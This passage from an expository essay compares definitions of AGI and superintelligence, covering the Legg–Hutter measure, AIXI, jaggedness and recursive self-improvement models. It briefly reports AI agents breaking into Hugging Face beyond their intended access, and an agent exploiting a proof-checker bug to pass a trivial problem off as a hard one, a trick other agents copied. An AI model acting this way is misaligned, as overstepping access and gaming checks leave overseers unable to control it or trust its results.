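The top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a system to outperform every individual human on most tasks. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) sets a higher standard. It uses "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Bostrom had asked whether organisations are superintelligences, whereas this definition uses them as the benchmark a superintelligence must exceed.

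One reason for choosing this standard is that a single AI system might run as millions of copies that interact with the world in parallel. It is hard to say whether those copies are one individual or a crowd, and therefore whether to compare the system with one person or many. Requiring the system to outperform the best organisations makes it unnecessary to answer that question.

Their test compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. The ASI must reliably outperform this group, which is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a big corporation.

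The date prevents the standard from rising as people acquire better tools. Without it, humans could in principle match an ASI at anything by building one of their own and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. They also let the humans organise themselves in the best way for each task, whether as one brilliant individual or a group of ideal size. The toughest opponent might be a single grandmaster in chess, but would probably be a company in aircraft design.

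Nobody can run this test as described because the group of experts is hypothetical, so a judge would have to estimate how far the experts would have got. That would be fairly easy if a machine took a few months to solve a problem that a large field had failed to solve in decades, but much harder if it only worked somewhat faster than a good laboratory. A spectacular result in one field would not be enough, since an ASI has to achieve such results in almost every field.

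| Definition | Whom the system must outperform | By how much | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2003 | The best human brains | "Vastly" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual human | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks |
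| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | "Reliably" | Virtually all tasks and domains |

These standards differ widely. Suppose a machine were slightly better than the best specialist at every kind of mental work, but a large laboratory could still outperform it. It would reach Morris and colleagues' top level, but it would not be an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. Bostrom's 1998 and 2003 definitions would also exclude it, because its lead over the best brains is small.

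Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. That description is close to what Aguirre calls "full AGI", so the same machine could count as an advanced AGI or as a weak superintelligence.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Words such as "vastly" and "greatly" don't specify an amount. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote DeepMind's 2026 report, proposed a formula that would give any system a numerical score. They started from ten existing definitions, mostly by psychologists, and looked for what these had in common. Their summary was that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

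An agent here is anything that acts. An environment responds to its actions with observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A more sophisticated player keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. They think almost any game, problem or test can take this form. They cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so an agent's expected score always lies between 0 and 1.

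The next step is to combine the scores. Since there are infinitely many possible environments, it is impossible to give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is simple by this measure, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its weighted scores over all computable environments:

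Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ stands for each environment in turn, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights in the sum would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
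| Score × weight | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | **0.5125** |
| Generalist's score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Score × weight | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 | **0.525** |

The generalist wins narrowly, even though the specialist scores much higher in the environment with the most weight. But breadth does not guarantee a win. If the specialist had scored 0.95 in the simplest environment, its total would have been 0.5375, which is enough to win.

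Real specialists usually do much worse, because their specialities are complex. If the same specialist scored 0.9 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in the simplest, its total would be only 0.2125. Deep Blue is an extreme case, because describing the rules of chess takes far more than three bits, so even superb play adds very little to the sum. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

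Their measure leaves out how much computing power the agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But the measure does favour agents that learn quickly from experience, as does Chollet's later definition, which also takes into account what a system knew at the start.

### Objections to the measure

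Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Simple environments count for more, so agents that reason this way tend to score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is easier to defend as advice about choosing between explanations than as a rule about which tasks matter. Most people would consider heart surgery a better sign of intelligence than a simple guessing game, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives the game much more weight.

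A related objection is that the measure covers every world a computer could simulate, while people care how machines will perform in this one. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. This would require additional assumptions about what those tasks are and would invalidate many of the mathematical results about which agents are best.

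The measure is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating a score by generating random environments and testing the agent in each. Legg and Veness worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

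As a result, nobody knows what score a human would get. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. Without a human score, we can't use the measure to establish where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues use it for a more limited purpose. They argue that intelligence is a continuum on which an ASI lies well above an AGI, and that a rough description of each is enough to discuss how one might lead to the other.

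### AIXI, the upper end of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent that reaches the formula's maximum, which he called AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with simpler ones given higher probability. It learns by acting, observing what happens and eliminating hypotheses that are inconsistent with its experience (*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2012). Before each action, it considers all possible futures under the remaining hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the coin game, it would consider fair coins, biased coins and every more elaborate rule that a program could express, and adjust their probabilities as evidence accumulated.

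AIXI experiments when the information it would gain is likely to increase its future reward, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. It therefore does not need a separate rule for when to experiment.

No computer, however fast, could run AIXI exactly, because AIXI depends on those same complexities, which no program can calculate. Even if someone supplied them, considering all those futures would take far too much computation to be practical. Programs can approximate AIXI, and they improve with more computing power. But according to Genewein and colleagues, the resources that brute-force versions need for each equal improvement grow very rapidly. They call the ideal "universal AI" and place it at the end of the continuum, which increasingly powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

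AIXI is the best agent only on average over all environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, pedestrians or anything else on Earth, so Google's driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues think it is fairer to compare AIXI with another learning method after both have had the same training data. A more specialised method could still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tasks grew.

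A more serious problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Something that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter knew this could change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It constructs starting assumptions that make one particular environment seem very likely. In that environment, everything is normal as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but the first departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with these assumptions follows the policy, however foolish, unless the reward it expects from doing so becomes very low. While it follows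 the policy, it never learns that departing from it would not actually end all reward.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the agent and the measure are built on different assumptions of this kind, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under the right measure. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Three years earlier, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined". The assumptions in the proof are contrived, and hardly anyone would choose them to test a real machine. But a fully objective measure would need a principled reason to exclude them, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a natural choice of reference machine. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, as long as people remember that it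 is relative to that choice.

AIXI also can't reason about itself as a physical part of its environment or about other agents exactly like it. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

### Why superintelligence is neither omniscient nor omnipotent

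Even a perfect reasoner can be wrong when its evidence is misleading. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or no?" The player wins each note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the more intelligent answer, because nothing in the player's experience gave any reason to expect to be shot.

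A superintelligence could learn more from the same evidence, which would reduce this kind of ignorance but not eliminate it. Genewein and colleagues point out that measurements have finite precision and that any system's knowledge is incomplete, which limits how well it can predict or control events. A superintelligence would also face logical limits. For example, no general procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop.

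Other limits are physical. Information can't travel faster than light, erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of it. Building things takes time and materials. Experiments on living organisms, economies and the weather take as long as the processes they study, unless the system can simulate those processes precisely enough.

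These limits rule out omnipotence, but Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from them whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Some of the limits are also less restrictive than they seem. For example, complexity theory suggests that the hardest cases of certain problems would take any computer impossibly long to solve, but approximate solutions are often good enough in practice.

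In his 2003 paper, Bostrom was much more confident. He thought the first superintelligence would likely be quick to develop any technology that people can currently foresee, including very powerful computers, the elimination of ageing and disease, and the revival of people preserved by freezing. No known limit rules out an end to ageing, but the claim that it would come quickly is harder to defend. A superintelligence might design a promising drug in an afternoon and still need decades to confirm that people who took it lived longer, unless it could simulate the human body accurately enough to replace a human trial.

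## Whether the two are separate thresholds

A machine could pass every test of AGI and still fail every test of superintelligence, so the two terms have different meanings. Researchers disagree about whether real machines will spend long between the two levels and whether anything important will change when they reach either one, and the difference in meaning doesn't settle either question.

### Two points on a continuum

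Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on the continuous Legg–Hutter scale, where nothing distinguishes the human score from the scores just below or above it. They conclude that AGI may not arrive as a single transformative event. If AI continues to accelerate, they expect a series of large changes across many areas of science and technology.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo also rejects a sharp boundary. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* quotes his proposal to treat AGI as a continuous spectrum and to compare machines with humans who have limited time. A machine might beat someone who has a minute to answer a question but lose to someone who has a month to finish a project. Genewein and colleagues' test of superintelligence, in which tens of thousands of experts have ten years, lies much further along this spectrum.

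A continuum can still contain thresholds. Temperature is continuous, yet water boils at a particular point. To find out whether intelligence has a similar threshold, researchers would need to know what machines can do at each score, which they can't tell from the score alone. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with similar scores may have very different abilities, and that real progress may be uneven even if the ideal measure rises smoothly.

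### Breadth and level as separate dimensions

If breadth alone makes a machine an AGI, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, then AGI and superintelligence are separate thresholds, because a machine can be general long before it is good at anything. The early chatbots, for example, were general by this standard but not superintelligent.

But breadth and level are not entirely independent. A model that often makes arithmetic mistakes can't do accounting, so improving its arithmetic also widens the range of work it can do. As Musser notes, current models can also broaden their abilities by calling on other programs to compensate for their weaknesses.

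Generality also comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their highest level for an agent that can carry out the entire range of human cognitive tasks, which no early chatbot could do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) claims that most experts still consider ChatGPT, like Siri, to be narrow AI. If a definition of AGI requires more breadth, a machine will take longer to meet it, and by then the machine will probably be better at its strongest subjects.

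### No natural stopping point at human level

Goertzel's remark that the human level is "an arbitrary point" suggests that there is no particular reason for machine ability to stop there. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, develops this argument in detail. It begins with the record of automation, in which computers that could do a task at all have usually gone on to do it far better and faster than people. In Go, programs went from never winning against the weakest professionals to never losing against the strongest within about a year. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days without studying any human games.

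Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although computers currently use far more energy than brains for comparable work. Developers can also expand a computer much more easily than evolution could expand the brain. Babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal, and a wider canal would have made it harder for women to walk upright. That limit is unrelated to how intelligent a mind can be. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. It expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range.

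This is a good argument that human intelligence is not the maximum possible, but weaker evidence that machines will quickly pass the human level in every field. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play itself any number of times and the rules determine who won. Few scientific or political questions provide such clear feedback. Developers need to tell whether a new system is better than the last, and this becomes harder once people can no longer judge the system's work. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem".

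Human level might also matter for machines that learn mostly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues describe the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis that such machines can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is correct, individual machines could get stuck near the level of the people they learned from. They don't claim to know whether it is correct, and they think large groups of such machines might still outperform human organisations.

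### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AGI matters as a threshold. They regard AI as a "normal technology" and think no level of capability has special significance for society. Nobody could doubt that the first nuclear bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate. By contrast, if a company announced that it had built AGI, people could dispute whether the system qualified, and nothing in the economy would change that day.

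The economic part of this argument depends on how technologies spread. Before a capable AI can transform an industry, someone has to develop useful products, workers have to learn to use them, and firms have to reorganise. This took decades for electricity and computers. People also move to work that machines don't yet do. Observers might therefore recognise only in retrospect which system transformed the economy.

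Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They reject the idea that humans must lose control once AI reaches some critical level of ability, because a system's power to act in the world depends partly on the access people give it.

Their argument about announcements is convincing. Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived triggered nothing in OpenAI's contracts and didn't make Astra any more useful. The argument about slow adoption applies less well to AI research, since a company can use a new model internally as soon as it has trained it. The distinction between capability and power is also weaker than it looks, because a capable system may obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Genewein and colleagues cite the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face as one of several incidents in which groups of agents reached their goals in unintended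 ways. Such incidents show that designers can't always decide how much power a system will have, though they don't establish a critical level of ability.

### A jagged profile

AGI is also hard to recognise because machines don't improve evenly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes much of this unevenness to missing abilities, such as monitoring one's own thinking, switching between approaches and understanding other people's minds. A person who can solve a difficult problem usually has these abilities, so we expect them to manage easier tasks too, but a machine that solves the same problem often fails at some easier ones.

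Consider an imaginary machine that examiners compare with the adult population in the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Domains | Machine's position among humans |
|---|---|
| General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, memory retrieval, speed | Above all humans |
| Visual processing, auditory processing | 60th percentile |
| Working memory | 30th percentile |
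| Long-term memory storage | 10th percentile |

Suppose one definition of AGI requires the machine's median domain to be at least at human level. The machine passes easily, because the fifth and sixth of its ten domains, ranked from worst to best, are both above all humans. Another definition might require every domain to reach the level of the median person. The machine fails that test because of its working memory and long-term memory storage. Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* (2026) that people who focus on AI's best performance tend to view its capabilities differently from people who focus on its worst. Here the two groups could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the machine is an AGI.

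Neither result makes it a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's, because both require very high performance in virtually every domain. This machine is superhuman in only six of the ten domains, and about nine in ten people are better at forming lasting memories. But in the "Levels of AGI" scheme, a general system reaches the top level if it outperforms all humans on most tasks, so a literal reading might classify the machine as an ASI. Under that scheme, however, a general system should also be able to learn new skills, which would be difficult with such a poor memory.

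Suppose its developers raise the two weak domains to the 50th percentile and change nothing else. When the machine first passes the strict test of AGI, it is already superhuman in six domains. Any machine with a similarly uneven profile would be superhuman in most domains by the time it passed. The effect would be greater under Aguirre's definition, because the strong domains would have longer to improve while the weak ones reached expert level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first real AGI to be superhuman on many tasks for the same reason. The definition doesn't require this, however, because a machine that improved evenly could reach the human median in every domain without being superhuman in any of them.

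Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. They give the machine a z-score for each task, which is the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average. They limit the scores to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these scores:

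J = √[(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the score on task i and z̄ is the average score. A machine that is equally far above or below the human average on everything has an index of zero. If "above all humans" counts as 3 and human abilities follow a bell curve, the imaginary machine's index is about 1.7. Raising the weak domains to the median reduces it only to about 1.4, so most of the unevenness remains when the machine passes the strict test.

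Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with two of Google's models and two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowers the index to 0.91. This suggests that AI may be becoming less jagged, but two tests are very little evidence. Gemini 3 Pro also averaged 14.25 correct answers out of 15 on the mathematics test. That left almost no room for improvement, so the gap was likely to narrow as visual reasoning improved.

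### The advantages of digital minds

These percentiles describe how well a single machine performs, but a digital mind also has advantages they don't capture. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of these advantages to an AI being a program whose code and memory can run on any sufficiently powerful computer.

One advantage is speed. Current models can read several books in seconds, and more computing power can make an AI think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can also be much larger than a person's. An operator can pause the program and resume it later, or move it to a better computer.

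An even greater difference is that an AI can be copied without loss. Training a second human specialist takes many years, but a hospital with an AI specialist can start another copy with the same knowledge and experience. When demand falls, it can stop the extra copies without losing anything they have learned.

Digital minds can also share experience. One copy can record everything it observed and did, and others can learn from the record. Copies with the same design can combine the changes that learning made to their networks. Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can merge networks to transfer whole sets of skills. But an AI that studies a record of another agent's actions doesn't always learn to act well itself.

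Brains also have some advantages. They use less energy, and their analogue computation might always be more efficient for some purposes. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication forces people to think in useful abstractions. Machines that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may have less need to develop them. But more computing power increases the advantages of digital machines, while people benefit from it only indirectly, through better tools. Even a machine that equals a human expert on each task could therefore do things that no expert can.

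### Ten thousand fast experts

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does the work of a human expert at 30 times human speed. In one year, the copies do 300,000 expert-years of work (10,000 × 30).

| | AI copies | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Speed | 30 times human speed | Human speed |
| Time | 1 year | 10 years |
| Expert-years of work | 300,000 | 300,000 |

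The total equals ten years of work by 30,000 people, roughly the size of the group in DeepMind's test of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI should finish the same tasks faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and the copies finish in a tenth of the time. The calculation may underestimate the copies' output, because a human expert works around 2,000 hours a year and copies that worked around the clock would do more than four times as much.

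But to pass the test, the machine must reliably outperform the human group on virtually all tasks, not just do as much work. Several things could prevent the copies from doing so.

If each idea in a long proof depends on the previous one, 10,000 copies may finish it no sooner than one. The extra speed still helps, because ten years of continuous human thought would take a copy four months. Most of the copies would therefore be useless for such a proof, but they would not necessarily be slower than the human group.

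In a ten-year biology project, researchers might spend four years thinking and six years waiting for cells to grow. The copies could do the thinking in less than two months, but they would still have to wait six years unless they could simulate the cells or run more experiments in parallel. Without either, the project would be only about 1.6 times faster. To make it ten times faster, they could spend no more than about eight months waiting.

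Human organisations use layers of management partly because people communicate slowly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly, which would remove some of these layers. However, nobody knows how far identical copies of an AI with different instructions can replace the diversity of a human group.

**Reliability.** A copy that has a 99% chance of getting each step right has only about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step project without an error. *Cognitive Dark Matter* notes that people can become less likely to fail as they work on a task, because they learn from it or have a new insight after a break. The copies could check one another, but they might all make the same mistake, and they might share bad methods as quickly as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried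 to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no means of punishing the cheats.

A lot of competent work doesn't always add up to a brilliant idea. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has suggested asking whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. The human group has an advantage because it can rely on its best member whenever one person would do better than a team. Among 30,000 people, that member may be far better than the average expert, while the copies of the AI all have the same ability.

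The copies would have the best chance in fields such as mathematics and programming, where they can do much of the work on a computer and check the results easily. They would probably fail in much of biology and engineering, and so would not meet a definition that covers virtually all tasks. They also fall short of Aguirre's minimum picture of superintelligence, which consists of many AGIs that are each much more capable than the best human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

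Still, the example shows that the distance between AGI and superintelligence depends partly on how many computers are available. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems running much faster than people, and think it would be hard to deny that such a collective was an ASI. If they are right, a company could cross the second threshold without building any single machine much more intelligent than a person.

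### Functional thresholds

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shares Aguirre's objection to "human-level" and adds that there is no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to combine the results. An alternative is to define a threshold by something a machine can accomplish, whether or not it resembles a person in other ways. This would avoid averaging uneven abilities, provided the test involves the actual work. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam despite lacking the memory and sustained reasoning a practising lawyer needs. It recommends using real tasks with economic consequences.

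One such threshold is the ability to automate AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Anthropic treats autonomous AI research and development as a key threshold for stronger safety measures. A machine might reach this threshold while failing a broad test of AGI, since designing and training a model doesn't require every human ability. Reaching it could also matter more than passing such a test, because better research tools might speed up all later progress. But automation comes in degrees, so a definition of the threshold has to specify how much of the research the AI does and how much human help it receives.

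Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests a more demanding threshold in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), which is met when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The AIs would have to maintain their own power stations and chip factories, so success at computer-based tasks would not be enough. Cotra argued for a clearer milestone after the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, a claim she disagreed with.

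In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra acknowledges that this point would come quite late, and that weaker versions of the threshold may be more useful for policy. For example, one could ask how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need expertise or can just follow the AIs' instructions.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decide against this definition partly because it might set a much higher standard than their own test. People with powerful AI tools could remain useful partners long after AI had surpassed organisations without them. They also warn that the definition could mislead, because even an ASI that needed no help with its thinking would still need people to decide which results they found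 worthwhile.

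## How long the step from one to the other might take

The longer the interval between AGI and superintelligence, the more time people would have to learn from machines that are roughly their equals before dealing with machines that far surpass them. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each new release were far more capable than the last, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A short interval would also leave less time to find and correct faults in a machine's goals.

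Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that fast progress in AI would not speed up everything equally. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their example, AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Attack and defence could keep pace with each other more easily in computer security, where AI can do most of the work on both sides.

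The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, the interval began several years ago, so people have already had some time to learn. It has not yet begun by Aguirre's definition of full AGI, and it may be short because the first machine to qualify would already be very capable.

### Four pathways from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could get from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. All of these can happen at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

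Scaling is the easiest to forecast because it has a long record. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these multiply to about 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats better algorithms as extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AGI that only a few organisations could afford at first would therefore soon be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

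It is less clear how much more intelligent each copy would become. Chess programs win by searching efficiently and ignoring most moves, because no computer could examine every possible game. Extra computing power may therefore achieve little without better ways of using it. Scaling also requires ever more money, energy and chips, and developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. AlphaZero avoided this problem by using extra computation to find better moves than its network would have picked immediately, then training the network on those moves. If language models can improve in a similar way, the shortage of text may slow progress rather than stop it.

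New methods could shorten the interval much more abruptly. Developers currently train a large neural network and then leave it mostly unchanged. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this is not enough even for AGI, and that future systems must have better memory and keep learning after release. Researchers might add these abilities to current models step by step, or replace the whole approach with one that needs far less data or energy. Forecasters can't extrapolate from breakthroughs that haven't happened, or know what new obstacles would come with them.

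Developers could also leave each AGI at human level and organise very large numbers of them, like the 10,000 fast experts in the earlier example. The agents might form automated companies, or trade in markets and use prices to find the most useful tasks. A company could expand such a group within hours by moving computers from other work to run many more copies. But researchers have a poor understanding of how a group's abilities arise from those of its members. Today's groups of AI agents often benefit only from working in parallel, not from specialising.

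Recursive self-improvement could make the interval shortest. AI can design better algorithms and chips, produce data and tools that later systems learn from, or divide work among specialists and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues compare these three mechanisms to genetic evolution, culture and cooperation among humans. They think one of the most plausible obstacles is the difficulty of telling whether a new system is better than the last (the evaluation problem). Work on hardware also has to wait for factories and physical experiments.

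Research tends to get harder as a field matures, which could slow this loop. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if effective compute kept growing tenfold annually, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Genewein and colleagues therefore think this difficulty may slow the loop only slightly. However, their argument applies to the thinking that research requires, not to the time experiments take.

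People could also deliberately slow any of these pathways, perhaps after a serious accident. Competition between companies and countries makes this harder, but opposition already has some effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

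### A simple model of the feedback

Forecasts that rely on recursive improvement range from an explosion to a brief spurt, and a small model shows why. Let R be the total amount of research done so far and S the capability of AI, measured by how fast it does research. Suppose that AI does all the research, so R grows at rate S, and that capability depends on accumulated research:

S = R^r

The exponent r measures how much capability increases with research. To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But AI now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

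If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 29 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| First two doublings together | 28 months | 24 months | 22 months |
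| First four doublings together | 79 months | 48 months | 35 months |
| First ten doublings together | 53 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because AI gets faster more quickly than research gets harder, and continues but slows down when r is below 1. The difference is hard to see at first, because two doublings take 22 months in the first case and 28 in the second. Ten doublings, after which AI does research about a thousand times as fast, take a few years in the first case and half a century in the second.

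Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so none of these totals is a forecast. The model also gives an impossible result when r is above 1. With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings take about 58 months, after which capability would be infinite. Something must stop the process before then, and a useful forecast has to consider what might stop it and how soon.

### What the model leaves out

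The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, an AI researcher's discovery speeds up research only after somebody has built it into the next system. Ord calls the time for one pass through this loop the generation time, and compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. The steps in AI research may last months or years.

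Ord proves that capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which makes the researchers twice as fast. They need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and reach infinite speed after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first ten take five and a quarter years instead of just under four. Speed then keeps doubling every three months, which is still very rapid progress, but it never becomes infinite.

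This limit is realistic because a large training run can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers might get around the limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training much more efficient. There is little evidence about how far either method could go.

Ord also points out that many such models describe growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. In these models, research lets the same computers run more human-level AI researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion". This could produce a superintelligent collective, but the models do not show how quickly any individual machine would become smarter. Ord still regards them as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that would achieve more.

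AI may also be much better at some parts of AI research than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". If training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, cutting one to almost nothing only halves the total, and further progress depends on the other. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

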